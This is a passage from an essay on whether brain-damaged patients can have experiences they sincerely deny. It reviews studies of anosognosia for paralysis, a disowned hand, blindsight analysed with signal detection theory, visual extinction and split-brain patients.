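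In *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) varied the patients' intention to move instead. They studied four paralysed patients who were unaware of their paralysis and four who were aware of it, using a realistic rubber hand that the patients took for their own left hand. They told the patient to move the hand, said that an experimenter would move it, or gave the patient no reason to expect movement. In the most important trials, the rubber hand stayed still. They then asked the patient whether the left hand had moved.

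The unaware patients were more likely to say the still hand had moved when they had meant to move it themselves than in the other two conditions. The aware patients did not claim it had moved, whatever the instructions. The result was U = 16, with P < 0.001. If each patient contributed one score, 16 is the highest possible U for two groups of four, which means every unaware patient showed the effect more strongly than every aware one. But the P value looks too small, because an exact test on eight people cannot give one below 1 in 70.

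The unaware patients could see that the hand was still when they expected someone else to move it, so their mistake can't be explained by neglect of the left side or a general inability to notice when an expectation fails. The mistake depended on their own intention to move the hand. But it doesn't follow that they felt it move. Healthy people can safely assume that a hand they have just tried to move has moved, and a patient who assumed the same would give the same answers even without feeling it move. The patients were also asked about the hand, not about what they felt.

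Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, found a way to detect the intention without relying on what patients say. If you draw straight lines with your right hand while drawing circles with your left, the lines become rounded, because the plan for one hand interferes with the other. The researchers blindfolded participants and recorded the right hand on a tablet computer, with six 12-second trials per condition. In one condition, participants drew vertical lines with the right hand alone. In the second, the researchers also asked them to draw circles with the left hand, and in the third, to imagine drawing circles with it.

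Three patients were unaware that their left arm was completely paralysed. When they tried to draw circles with it while drawing lines with the right hand, the lines became rounded, about as much as in ten healthy people who moved both hands. The effect was statistically significant in each of the three patients. It did not appear in five patients who knew they were paralysed, or in two people with motor neglect, who are able to move the left hand but tend not to use it. After each two-handed trial, participants rated how well the left hand had drawn, from 0 (it did not move) to 4. The unaware patients' ratings were 3, 4 and 4, while every aware patient gave 0.

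These three patients' brains had planned a circle in enough detail to disturb the other hand, so the patients were not just making up an answer when the examiner asked. This is strong evidence against Heilman's version, at least for them, but weaker evidence that the plan *caused* the false belief, because the belief could instead have caused the plan. Garbarini and colleagues suggest that the aware patients may not have tried to move a hand they knew to be useless. They add that the aware patients' motor systems may have learned, over weeks of paralysis, to stop planning such movements. But the unaware patients had been ill for about as long (28 to 62 days, against 25 to 60), so time alone would not have been enough.

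### Does the arm feel as if it is moving?

C.C. was wrong about her hand, but she could have been right about her experience if she felt her hand touch the examiner's finger. She may instead have felt nothing and only believed that she had moved. Even then, she was not necessarily wrong about her experience, because the examiner never asked her what she felt. Her answer would be a false affirmation only if she would also have said that she felt the movement.

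Some people feel movements that aren't happening. *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity* quotes a patient who had recently recovered from anosognosia for hemiplegia and said, when trying to raise an arm, "It feels like it's rising, but it's not." *Illusory hand movements in the absence of asomatognosia, spatial neglect and anosognosia* describes BG, an 80-year-old woman with left-sided weakness after a stroke, who reported illusory movements of her hand but was aware of her condition. People who have lost an arm can also feel a phantom arm move while knowing it isn't there.

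Amputees provide the best evidence that the patients in the drawing study felt something. Garbarini and colleagues cite experiments by Franz and Ramachandran, which found the same rounding effect in amputees who vividly felt themselves moving a phantom arm, but not in amputees who lacked this feeling and whose arm had been paralysed long before they lost it. If the effect goes with felt movement in amputees, it may do so in unaware patients too. But this is an analogy from intact brains, and we can't conclude from it that damaged brains work the same way. A motor plan can also shape a movement without the person being conscious of the plan.

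Ordinary imagination is a less likely explanation, because none of Garbarini and colleagues' groups drew rounder lines when they only imagined drawing circles. The unaware patients might still have had sensations that came from the attempt to move rather than from the arm.

C.C.'s clapping is harder to explain as a complete illusion. She accepted that there was no sound, so she apparently wasn't hallucinating one. She may have felt her hands meet and, strangely, not been troubled by the silence. Or she may have felt only her right hand, which really was moving, and believed without feeling it that her left hand was meeting it.

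I would guess from the reports of recovered patients and amputees that some unaware patients do feel the arm move. But the feeling is not enough to produce a false belief, since BG, the amputees and the recovered patient all had it without forming one.

### Why does the patient go on believing it?

In the largest lesion study of the condition up to that time, Pacella and colleagues looked for the additional damage. They had brain scans from 174 people with a right-hemisphere stroke and severe paralysis of the left arm, of whom 95 were unaware of the paralysis and 79 were aware of it. They mapped the tissue each stroke had destroyed and estimated which long-distance connections it had probably cut.

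The unaware group tended to have disconnections in three networks: the premotor loop, which helps to plan and monitor movement; part of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, memory and thinking about oneself; and a network that directs attention to things that matter. Damage to all three, together with certain areas of grey matter, explained the condition better than damage to any one network. This combination also predicted unawareness better than a model based only on age, education, lesion size, time since the stroke, severity of paralysis, neglect and memory. Pacella and colleagues conclude that unawareness requires a fault in monitoring movement, combined with trouble recognising the importance of the failure and updating beliefs about oneself.

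That would explain how someone could have the illusion without believing it. However, Pacella and colleagues sorted patients by an interview about their paralysis, not by whether they claimed to be moving. The unaware group included people who accepted the paralysis once an examiner had demonstrated it. The study is therefore better evidence about why patients deny being paralysed than about whether they feel movement.

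Salvato, Casile and colleagues returned to missing feedback in *Proprioception as a sensory root for body and motor awareness* (2025). They tested 46 people an average of 3.6 days after a right-hemisphere stroke. With the patient's eyes closed, an examiner put the affected arm in one of six positions, and the patient described the position and copied it with the other arm. After allowing for paralysis, the expected score was 2.3 out of 6 for patients who were unaware of their paralysis and 3.9 for the rest. Frith and his colleagues would expect this, because patients who can't feel where their arm is get little warning that it hasn't moved.

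Salvato and colleagues describe their evidence as causal, which seems too strong. Only seven of their patients were unaware of their paralysis, and a stroke could damage both position sense and awareness without one loss causing the other. Loss of feeling also can't be necessary for unawareness. AB, one of Garbarini and colleagues' unaware patients, had normal touch and position sense on examination, yet rated the motionless left hand's drawing 3 out of 4. A damaged comparator fits AB's case better than missing feedback does.

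Seeing themselves from outside can sometimes correct patients' belief that they can move. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a severely unaware woman who watched a video of herself failing to reach out with her left hand when an examiner asked her to. She became aware of her paralysis at once and stayed aware. She was not trying to move while she watched, so on the motor-control account she had no prediction to compete with what she saw. This explains why she believed the video, but not why she still believed it the next time she tried to move. She later said that while she was unaware she had kept hoping she could move, so wishing may have helped to sustain her false belief.

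A 2026 editorial, *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia*, summarises Kim and colleagues' systematic review of treatments. In some treatments, patients observed themselves and compared what they had intended with what had happened. These treatments led to lasting improvement more consistently than those aimed at neglect. If neglect were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite.

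### Patients who partly know

Some patients behave as though they know about the paralysis they deny. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou mention people who say they are not paralysed but stay in bed, and others who admit they are paralysed and then try to walk. In one experiment, patients were slower to respond to words connected with paralysis. In another, patients who overrated their own ability to walk gave a more realistic answer when the examiner asked, in effect, "How well would *I* walk if I were in your state?"

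Cocchini and colleagues, whose work Garbarini and colleagues discuss, gave unaware patients tasks that people usually do with two hands but can manage with one. Most patients acted as if both hands worked, but some used a one-handed method from the start. The three unaware patients Garbarini and colleagues tested all approached everyday tasks as if they had two good hands, so their drawings do not show whether a patient with some hidden knowledge of the paralysis would plan movements the same way.

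Other patients discover their paralysis when they try to move. NS, a 27-year-old man, had been unaware of his paralysis for more than a year after a head injury. When an examiner asked him to lift his left arm and leg, he strained and said with surprise, "oh, dear me, it's not moving." This awareness did not last. Still, NS noticed an error signal when he tried to move, whereas C.C. claimed to have moved, so a single explanation is unlikely to fit both.

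Bisiach and Berti suggested that a patient with this partial knowledge might experience the paralysis while denying it, because one part of his experience is cut off from the part he can introspect and talk about. If they are right, such patients would be falsely denying an experience they have. *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity* argues that the evidence does not require this. A patient may know that he can't walk to the shops but never connect this with a weak leg. Or his awareness may depend on what he is doing. Speaking engages the left hemisphere and may draw attention away from the damaged right one, so that he loses track of the paralysis just when someone asks about it. Some of the evidence may not involve experience at all, since a word can slow a person's response without his being conscious of why.

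Awareness can also return briefly if a doctor runs cold water into the patient's ear, which stimulates the balance organs. Cappa and colleagues reported this in 1987, and Rode and colleagues in 1992. On Berti's account, the stimulation activates the insula and premotor cortex and briefly gets what is left of the comparator working. It might instead return attention to the damaged hemisphere. It is hard to see why cold water would remove a person's motive for denying bad news. The recovery also means that the stroke had not destroyed everything the patient needed to recognise the paralysis.

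This short period of awareness would be a good time to ask a patient what she feels when she tries to lift her arm. If she said that it still seemed to rise but that she now knew it hadn't, the stimulation would have changed her judgment but not the illusion. If she said that the arm felt dead, the stimulation would probably have changed her experience as well.

### Touch on a disowned hand

Some people with right-hemisphere damage say that a paralysed arm or hand belongs to someone else. This condition, called somatoparaphrenia, is not just a result of failing to notice paralysis. *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) describes five patients who disowned a limb but were aware that it was paralysed.

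People who disown a hand often can't feel touch on it either. *Feeling touches in someone else's hand* (Bottini, Bisiach and colleagues, 2002) describes a woman with severe loss of touch in her left hand, which she believed was her niece's. She failed to report touches on that hand when asked to report touches on her own hand, but reported them when asked to report touches on her niece's hand. Signals from the hand must have been reaching her brain, or the change of wording could not have restored her ability to report the touches.

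Bottini and colleagues think the instruction briefly removed a conflict between her belief about the hand and her ability to perceive touch on it. They suggest that her numbness and her delusion both came from a disturbed image of her own body. On this view, expectation changed what she felt, and a touch on the hand she did not count as hers became conscious only when she expected a touch on her niece's hand rather than her own.

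But she may have felt the touches all along. If she believed the hand was her niece's, "no" was a reasonable reply when someone asked about her own hand. She would have been wrong only about whose hand it was, and the examiners would have wrongly concluded that it was numb.

The new instruction might also have lowered her response criterion, so that she said "yes" to a signal too faint to mention before. Trials without any touch can reveal whether someone has become readier to say "yes", but not whether a touch she correctly reports under one instruction went unfelt under the other. A more helpful test would be to ask her to report anything she felt, without naming a hand. If she then reported the touches, the wording of the earlier question would explain why she hadn't reported them before. If she stayed silent, the case for a change in feeling would be stronger, although she might still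 have felt the touches without realising it.

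## Is blindsight unconscious vision or faint vision that the patient denies?

Blindsight raises much the same question as the touches on the disowned hand. A patient who says he sees nothing but guesses well above chance may be using visual information that never becomes conscious, or he may have a faint visual experience and deny it. We have much more evidence about blindsight because a few patients have taken part in experiments for decades.

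### How researchers found it

According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to demonstrate blindsight, in 1973. Their patients had damage to the occipital lobe and insisted that they saw nothing in part of the visual field. But when the researchers asked them to point to where they guessed a stimulus was, they pointed to the right place.

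The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues named blindsight while studying a patient known as DB, who lost the left half of his visual field after damage to the right primary visual cortex. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes their tests. DB first moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, but his eye movements matched its position only weakly. He did much better pointing with a finger, especially if the stimulus was large. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance.

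DB seems to have told the X from the O by the direction of its lines, and was probably not recognising the letters. Weiskrantz later found that DB's accuracy fell to chance when both figures contained lines at the same angles, and that DB could not say whether two letters in his blind field were the same or different.

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips reviews the evidence on GY, the most studied patient. GY lost almost all the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere as a result of a road accident when he was eight. He also lost most of his sight on the right, and as a boy he walked into lamp-posts.

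In 1997 Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black disc in GY's blind field during one of two short intervals and asked him which. In this forced-choice test he had to answer even if he thought he had seen nothing, so guessing would have made him right about half the time. When GY knew where the disc might appear, he was right on 98% of trials at one position and 97% at another. He reported being aware of something on 65% of trials at the first position and 62% at the second. He therefore reported no awareness on more than a third of the trials, and even if all his mistakes fell on those trials, he was right on more than 90% of them.

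Not everyone with this kind of damage has blindsight. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* reports that 12 people with hemianopia scored between 44% and 55% on forced-choice tests, and that no one's score differed significantly from chance.

### "It looks like nothing at all"

Blindsight patients do not always report a complete blank. DB sometimes had a "feeling" that a figure was smooth or jagged. GY compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow on a black background, and to a mouse under a blanket. EY, another of Weiskrantz's patients, could reach for a light. He said it looked like nothing at all, but he had an impression that something was there.

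In what Weiskrantz called type 1 blindsight, the patient reports nothing. In type 2, he reports a feeling that something happened but does not count it as seeing. The same patient can have type 1 on one trial and type 2 on the next, as GY did with the black disc. Only type 1 would be vision without any experience, because in type 2 the patient acknowledges some kind of experience and the question is whether it is visual.

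The two types can be hard to tell apart. GY once said that his awareness score for some low-contrast stimuli ought to be "minus one or minus two". Phillips points out that nobody can be less than unaware, and concludes that some of what GY called unawareness was very dim awareness. But GY may have been rating how sure he was that he had seen nothing.

### Signal detection theory

Healthy people can show something like blindsight. In the 1890s Boris Sidis and others showed people figures that were too faint or too far away to see clearly. The participants complained that they couldn't see the figures, but their guesses were much more accurate than chance. Sidis thought that a hidden second self had perceived the figures. Signal detection theory later offered a simpler explanation.

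On this theory, a person looking for a faint light receives a signal from the visual system. There is some signal even without a light, because neurons are always somewhat active. The strength of this background activity, called noise, varies from moment to moment in a bell curve. A light adds to the noise, which shifts the whole curve towards higher values. The person's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the curves with and without the light, measured in standard deviations.

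Suppose a woman has a sensitivity of 1.5, meaning that her signal averages 0 when the screen is blank and 1.5 when there is a light, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She is cautious and says "seen" only if the signal is above her response criterion of 2.5.

1. When there is a light, the signal has to be a full standard deviation above its own average to reach 2.5. That happens on 16% of trials, so she says "not seen" on the other 84%.
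2. When there is no light, the signal has to be 2.5 standard deviations above its average, so she wrongly says "seen" on only 0.6% of trials.
3. In a forced-choice test, the light appears in one of two intervals. She picks the interval with the stronger signal, so her criterion makes no difference. The signal from the interval with the light is stronger by 1.5 on average. The difference between two varying signals has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. She is wrong only when the difference falls below zero, which is 1.5 ÷ 1.41 = 1.06 standard deviations below its average. That happens 14% of the time, so she is right 86% of the time.

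We can also leave out every pair in which either signal was strong enough for her to say "seen". In the remaining pairs she would have denied seeing anything in either interval, but she still picks the right one about 83% of the time.

If she moved her criterion to the midpoint between the two averages, her reports would change a lot, but her sensitivity would stay the same.

| | Cautious criterion (2.5) | Neutral criterion (0.75) |
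|---|---|---|
| Says "seen" when there is a light | 16% | 77% |
| Says "seen" when there is no light | 0.6% | 23% |
| Picks the correct interval | 86% | 86% |

A denial is therefore weak evidence that an experience was absent. The woman could have had a faint experience on most of the trials where she said "not seen", but required a stronger one before she said "yes". The same doubt applies to inattentional blindness and to extinction, in which a brain-damaged patient misses one of two things shown together. But the calculation doesn't show that she did have an experience, because it concerns only the strength of a signal and would apply equally to a smoke alarm.

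### The case for faint vision

Phillips argues that blindsight is conscious vision that is badly degraded and unlike ordinary sight, and that patients don't acknowledge it because they use a cautious criterion. GY's criterion was cautious when Azzopardi and Cowey tested him with static and moving targets in *Blindsight and visual awareness*. When he had to say whether a stimulus was there, his criterion was 1.867 standard deviations above the neutral midpoint, compared with 1.75 for the woman in the example. In forced choice, he had almost no bias.

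GY's responses also depended on the wording of the instructions. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white stimulus at various places in his blind field. He hardly ever pressed a button when told to press if he saw something, but he pressed it for large parts of the same region when told to press if he was *aware* of something. EY showed the same pattern. If GY had no experience of the stimulus, it isn't obvious why changing the verb made such a difference.

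He sometimes even used the word "seeing", as when he said he was "seeing a lot" in the experiment with the black disc. In another of Stoerig and Barth's experiments, he adjusted a display in his good field until it looked like a moving bar in his blind field, and settled on a moving texture of low contrast. He judged the direction of movement about equally well in the two matched displays, as one would expect if he was relying on similar experiences in both.

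Phillips thinks patients would deny having such experiences because of how strange the experiences must be. Alexander and Cowey found that GY could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly, but failed completely if they uncovered the patch slowly or if it appeared while his eyes were shut. A person who could see colours would not need to watch the patch arrive. GY explained that red gave him a stronger feeling than green. He may have been aware only that something in that place had changed, and how much it stood out, without seeing any colour or shape. Someone with normal sight in the other half of the visual field might well hesitate to call this seeing.

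GY may have had other reasons for caution. He had thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, and the experiments were long and dull. He had also read the papers about himself and appeared in documentaries, and he was famous for responding to things he could not see. Phillips suggests this gave him some motive not to say he saw them. But such a motive would explain a general reluctance better than GY's actual reports, which varied with the stimulus and often acknowledged awareness.

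A cautious criterion might also explain GY's behaviour in an experiment by Persaud and Cowey. They showed him a pattern in the upper or lower part of his blind field and asked him to name the part where it was *not*. With strong patterns, he wrongly named the part where it was on 62% of trials. When told to name where it was, he did so on 64%. Persaud and Cowey concluded that the information was unconscious, since he would otherwise have used it to avoid naming the pattern's location. But when asked where the pattern was not, GY may have named the part that seemed stronger unless he definitely saw the pattern, in which case he named the other part. If he hardly ever counted himself as definitely seeing it, he would have named the pattern's location about as often under either instruction, as he did. Nobody recorded what rule he used, so this shows only that the result is compatible with faint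 vision.

### Michel and Lau's reply

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau accept that patients are sometimes aware of something, especially when a stimulus moves quickly and has high contrast. They base their argument on faint, static or slow-moving stimuli, for which GY often reported no awareness.

Their main evidence is a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli in GY's good field until he discriminated them no better than those in his blind field. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and only 3% in the blind one. If tiredness or modesty had made him cautious, it should have made him report awareness less often in both fields.

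Phillips replies that people can do equally well by relying on quite different experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of the lamp that a traffic light means stop, while someone who can't perceive shapes relies on its colour. GY may likewise have done equally well in both fields, but found the experience in his blind field too odd to report.

Michel and Lau object that GY was as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field as in the good one. So he was not generally cautious about the blind field, though he was worse there at betting on the answers he got right. They also cite evidence that healthy people find it difficult to use different criteria for different places at once. These points make Phillips's explanation less likely but don't rule it out. GY had lived for decades with the difference between his two fields, and he could have been confident in his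 guesses while still refusing to call what they were based on awareness.

Michel and Lau also doubt that a vague experience could account for precise answers. If GY was aware only that *something* had happened, he could not have used that awareness to identify it. Whether this objection holds depends on the task. A vague feeling that is stronger for red than for green is enough to tell the two apart, provided that nothing else differs. But such a feeling would not help him recognise the expression on a face, and Phillips cites experiments in which GY discriminated between emotional expressions.

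Their most important disagreement is about the criterion. Phillips takes it to be a rule for answering, applied to an experience the person already has. Michel and Lau think there is also a *perceptual* criterion, a level that neural activity must reach before there is any experience. They point out that neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but we don't constantly have faint experiences of elephants. If brain damage weakened the signals from GY's blind field and his perceptual criterion stayed where it was, the signals could guide his guesses without causing an experience, and he would not have been too cautious when he said "no".

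Phillips thinks that a second criterion needlessly complicates the theory. Michel and Lau cite illusions that change what people report about a stimulus without changing how well they can detect it, apparently by altering how things look. If they are right, we cannot tell from a patient's cautious criterion whether he had the experience he denied, because either kind of criterion can produce the same pattern of "yes" and "no" answers.

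### Was GY's yes/no sensitivity lower?

If blindsight were just a cautious criterion for saying "yes", GY should have had the same underlying sensitivity whether he was choosing between two intervals or answering "yes" or "no" about one. Azzopardi and Cowey tested this in 1997. Forced choice is easier because the person can compare two intervals, so signal detection theory predicts that measured sensitivity will be √2 times the yes/no value. This held for healthy people and for GY's good field. For static stimuli in his blind field, his forced-choice sensitivity was more than √2 times his yes/no sensitivity.

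A constant criterion, however cautious, can't produce that result, because the method measures sensitivity separately from the criterion. *The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review, describes the usual interpretation, which is that some information was available for choosing between the intervals but not for detecting the stimulus, and was therefore not conscious. But when Azzopardi and Cowey used moving stimuli in 1998, the gap between choosing and detecting disappeared. For movement, at least, GY's results were as expected from someone with poor vision and a cautious criterion.

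Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that GY's criterion for static stimuli was unstable. Suppose the woman's criterion still averages 2.5 but varies from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 1. In a yes/no test this has the same effect as doubling the variance of her signal, so her sensitivity appears to fall from 1.5 to 1.5 ÷ √2, or 1.06. In forced choice she doesn't use the criterion, so her measured sensitivity is still √2 × 1.5, or 2.12. That is twice her yes/no value, not the √2 times expected from the rule. GY's answers to static stimuli also depended on his previous answers in a way that fits a drifting criterion.

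Phillips accepts this explanation and suggests that GY's criterion drifted because he didn't use static objects in his blind field in daily life, and so had no practice judging them. Michel and Lau think it drifted because he had no experience of the stimuli to anchor it. Phillips's explanation seems to require that patients use movement in the blind field more than static objects in daily life, and Michel and Lau note that there is no evidence of this. Neither side has evidence about what caused the drift, so the 1997 result doesn't favour either explanation.

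Sensitivity is also difficult to measure in unusually cautious people. If the woman said "seen" on 16 of 100 trials with a light and on one of 100 blank trials, a researcher would estimate her sensitivity at 1.33. One more false alarm would lower the estimate to 1.06. Phillips (2019) raised this kind of problem about two patients with very cautious criteria in a study of hemianopia by Garric and colleagues. The problem is less serious for the 1997 result because Azzopardi and Cowey used several levels of response instead of a single "yes" or "no".

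Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same gap between forced-choice and yes/no performance in two macaques after removing the left primary visual cortex. In the forced-choice version, a target always appeared in one of two places in the affected field, and the monkeys looked at the correct place on 94% and 92% of trials. In the yes/no version, some trials had no target, and the monkeys had to keep their eyes still on those. Their forced-choice scores predicted that they would look at the correct place on 88% and 85% of the trials with a target, but they did so on only 51% and 58%. They showed no such shortfall with very faint targets in the unaffected field.

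Excessive caution can't explain this, because the monkeys were biased towards "yes" in the affected field. An unstable criterion might explain it. Yoshida and Isa go too far in concluding that the monkeys resemble GY, whose visual experience they describe as completely abolished. GY reported moving shadows, and when a monkey doesn't move its eyes, it has made a decision about how to get juice, which may have little to do with whether it experienced the target.

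### Asking for more than yes or no

Some researchers have let patients grade their awareness, usually on a four-point scale of "no experience", "weak experience", "almost clear experience" and "clear experience". Overgaard and colleagues (2008) tested a woman known as GR, who denied all awareness when she had to answer yes or no. When she used the four-point scale, she seemed to do better than chance only when she had vague but conscious vision. Some of her visual cortex may have survived, so she was perhaps not a typical case.

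Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) used both kinds of question with SL, another woman with carefully mapped brain damage. Given only the options "seen" and "guessed", she answered "guessed" for experiences that she rated as weak on a four-option scale. When she reported no experience, her answers were no better than chance. Phillips takes this as strong support for his view.

Michel and Lau point out that SL was at chance overall in four of the five tasks, even though she reported some awareness on more than half the trials. In those four tasks, her experience did not help her make the required judgments, so it is not surprising that she was also at chance on the trials without experience. SL's results are therefore good evidence that a yes/no question can miss a weak experience, but not that such experiences explain a patient's correct answers.

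A graded scale can also prompt patients to report experience. Three of the four options describe some experience, so a patient who has only a hunch might choose "weak experience" because it seems the closest fit. Researchers could check for this by including trials with no stimulus. If she chose "weak experience" just as often on those trials, her ratings would be poor evidence of what she saw.

### What would tell the two readings apart?

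To show that a patient has a separate unconscious source of information, researchers would have to show that the patient is more accurate than a single signal allows. Correct answers from a patient who reports no experience would not be enough. The woman in the example was using a single signal that could have been conscious throughout, yet she answered correctly in 83% of the pairs in which she would have said "not seen" both times. Even with a neutral criterion, she would be right in about 73% of such pairs.

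One test would be to give a patient long practice with static stimuli in the blind field, with feedback after each answer, and then compare yes/no and forced-choice sensitivity again. If Phillips is right that lack of practice makes the criterion drift, practice should steady it and close the gap between the two sensitivities. If the criterion became steady but the gap remained, some information would be affecting the patient's choices but not his judgments about whether anything was there, which would be strong evidence against a single conscious signal. If the gap closed, Michel and Lau could still be right, because their perceptual criterion is compatible with a single signal that guides guesses without causing an experience.

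Asking patients to match what they experience in the blind field to a display in the good field would help distinguish unconscious vision from faint vision that they deny. GY could do this for movement. Michel and Lau report that he found no match for static stimuli, because whenever the display in his good field was strong enough to see, he said it was simply "visual", unlike what he was aware of in the blind field. Researchers could add a blank display to the options. If a patient consistently chose the blank as a perfect match while discriminating static stimuli with 80% or 90% accuracy, that would be the best evidence so far of vision without experience. If he instead chose a faint display, and was about as accurate with it in his good field, Phillips's reading would be more likely. Neither result would be proof, since a patient can be wrong about whether two experiences match.

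### Is the denial false?

On Michel and Lau's reading, a patient who says he experienced nothing is right, even though his brain has information about the stimulus. Blindsight can be false denial only on Phillips's reading, and even then many of the patient's denials may be true. If GY meant by "I don't see anything" that he saw no *object*, he was correct, as Phillips acknowledges. If he was too bored to attend and said "no" out of habit, he may have formed no judgment to report. And if he thought there might have been something but kept to a strict rule for saying "yes", he was cautious but not mistaken about his experience.

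GY's denials would be false only if he had faint experiences and sincerely believed that he had none. The evidence for residual experience is strongest for moving and high-contrast stimuli, but GY often said that he was aware of something when shown these, or even that he saw it. He most consistently denied awareness of faint, static stimuli, for which there is the least evidence that he experienced anything.

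## Can someone have an experience and sincerely deny it?

In 1991, Hartmann and colleagues described a man who took in a lot of visual detail but still said that he saw nothing. He is a better candidate for false denial than GY.

### The man who could read but said he was blind

Hartmann and colleagues described a patient who regarded himself as blind, although a small patch of his primary visual cortex had survived. He could often identify a single word or a famous face shown in the upper right of his visual field. They put his accuracy at more than 50%, far better than guessing when the answer could be almost any word or famous person. He denied seeing anything, and when asked how he knew the answers, he said "it clicks". Block calls the case "Reverse Anton's Syndrome" and sees no obvious reason in the man's circumstances for lying or self-deception.

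Block is best known for arguing that experience can occur without access, but he thought this man might have had access without experience, in which case the man's denial would be true. The man had damage to both parietal lobes as well as the visual cortex. The neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale had proposed that visual experience requires both attention and activity in the ventral stream, a pathway from the back of the brain into the temporal lobe that helps identify objects. If the parietal damage had blocked that attention, the man could have identified a word without experiencing how it looked, like Block's imaginary super-blindsighter.

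The man may instead have seen the words and wrongly believed he hadn't. Michel and colleagues think that people keep their old beliefs about their sight until an error signal corrects them. If this man had once been completely blind, he might have gone on believing he was blind after sight returned in a small part of his visual field. His correct answers should have made him doubt this, but people with Anton syndrome also keep their beliefs despite the evidence. Or he may have used "see" to mean having a view of the room, and not counted an isolated word in one corner.

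He also did no better than chance when asked whether the room was lit or dark. If he had experienced dark letters on a white card, he should have been able to work out that the light was on, so this result favours Block's reading. It isn't decisive, because he may have answered a question about the whole room from the much larger part of his visual field where he really was blind. A better test would have been to ask whether the letters on the card were thick or thin, or how large they were. If he could name the word but knew nothing about its appearance, he was probably right that he hadn't seen it.

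Dehaene's global workspace theory may not have to count the denial as false, even though the man could report the word and reason from it. Perhaps only the answer reached the workspace, not how the letters looked. In that case he was conscious of a thought about a word, and "I didn't see it" was true.

### Pictures that disappear when there are two

People with visual extinction, which usually follows damage to the right parietal lobe, can see a picture on either side when it appears alone. When pictures appear on both sides at once, they often miss the one on the left. Researchers commonly attribute this to a bias in attention that puts the left picture at a disadvantage when there is also one on the right.

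Rees and colleagues (2000), in *Unconscious activation of visual cortex in the damaged right hemisphere*, scanned the brain of GK, a man with extinction, while he looked at faces and houses. He pressed a button to show whether he had seen a picture on the left, on the right or on both sides. When there were two, he usually reported only the right one. The researchers compared the trials on which he missed the left picture with trials that had only a right picture. He gave the same answer in both, so his answer could not explain any difference in brain activity. The missed pictures activated the primary visual cortex and nearby areas of the right hemisphere, in much the same place and with much the same timing as a single left-hand picture that he saw.

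Missed faces also produced some activity in an area that responds particularly to faces, but the effect was weak. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a trial every three seconds instead of every nine, which gave them more data. *Neural correlates of conscious and unconscious vision in parietal extinction* reports that this time missed faces produced a robust response in that area.

In healthy people, activity in the ventral stream closely matches what they say they see. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, therefore suggested that this activity might be visual experience. If so, GK experienced the faces he said he hadn't seen, and his parietal damage had only cut off his access to the experience. Block offered this as an option worth investigating.

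But elaborate processing also happens in cases where few people would say there is experience. Block himself mentions experiments in which a number word, hidden by other images shown just before and after it, affected how participants prepared a hand movement, even though they could not tell better than chance whether there had been a word. *Singularity and consciousness* (de Haan, Scholte and colleagues, 2021) describes a man who could no longer recognise faces. When he had to choose the right name for a familiar face from five names, he did no better than chance, but his skin's electrical response distinguished the right name from the wrong ones. We need not conclude that he had a feeling of recognition and denied it.

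Brain activity also differed between seen and missed pictures. Block had relied partly on an early finding that missed faces produced as much activity as seen ones. As GK recovered, he missed the left picture on only 28% of two-picture trials, so the researchers could compare trials on which he missed it with trials on which he saw both. Driver, Vuilleumier and colleagues (2001) report in *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Evoked Potential Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Vision* that ventral areas of his right hemisphere and parietal and frontal areas of his left were more active when he saw the left picture. A second patient, CW, missed 68% of left-hand faces and showed a similar pattern. In electrical recordings from GK, the early visual responses over his damaged hemisphere seemed to be absent when he missed the picture.

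The frontal and parietal differences are hard to interpret because GK also gave a different answer on the trials where he saw both pictures. The difference in his visual areas is stronger evidence against the idea that he saw the missed pictures as well as the ones he reported. The missed pictures could still have caused a fainter experience, which he did not count as seeing because his response criterion was too strict.

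A patient might also be in a state between seeing the left picture and not seeing it. Extinction gets worse when the two stimuli share the property the patient has to report, such as colour. A patient might take in the colour red from both sides without registering that there were two red things. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher has suggested that a perception becomes conscious when the brain ties its features to a particular time and place. If the brain failed to do this for one of the objects, the patient would be right to say that he saw one object, even if information from the other had affected him.

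### When speech and the left hand disagree

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives visual signals from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. In the best-known experiments, researchers showed these "split-brain" patients a picture on the left, so that only the right hemisphere received it directly. The patients said they had seen nothing, but could pick out or draw the object with the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient, Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but couldn't explain why he had drawn it.

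Drawing a hat in response to the name of a state takes more than a reflex. If Joe's right hemisphere supported experience of its own, he is a more convincing case than GK of someone having an experience he doesn't report. But a false denial requires a single subject who has the experience and judges that it is absent. If the operation left Joe with two subjects, the one who said he saw nothing was telling the truth, because only the other had seen the word.

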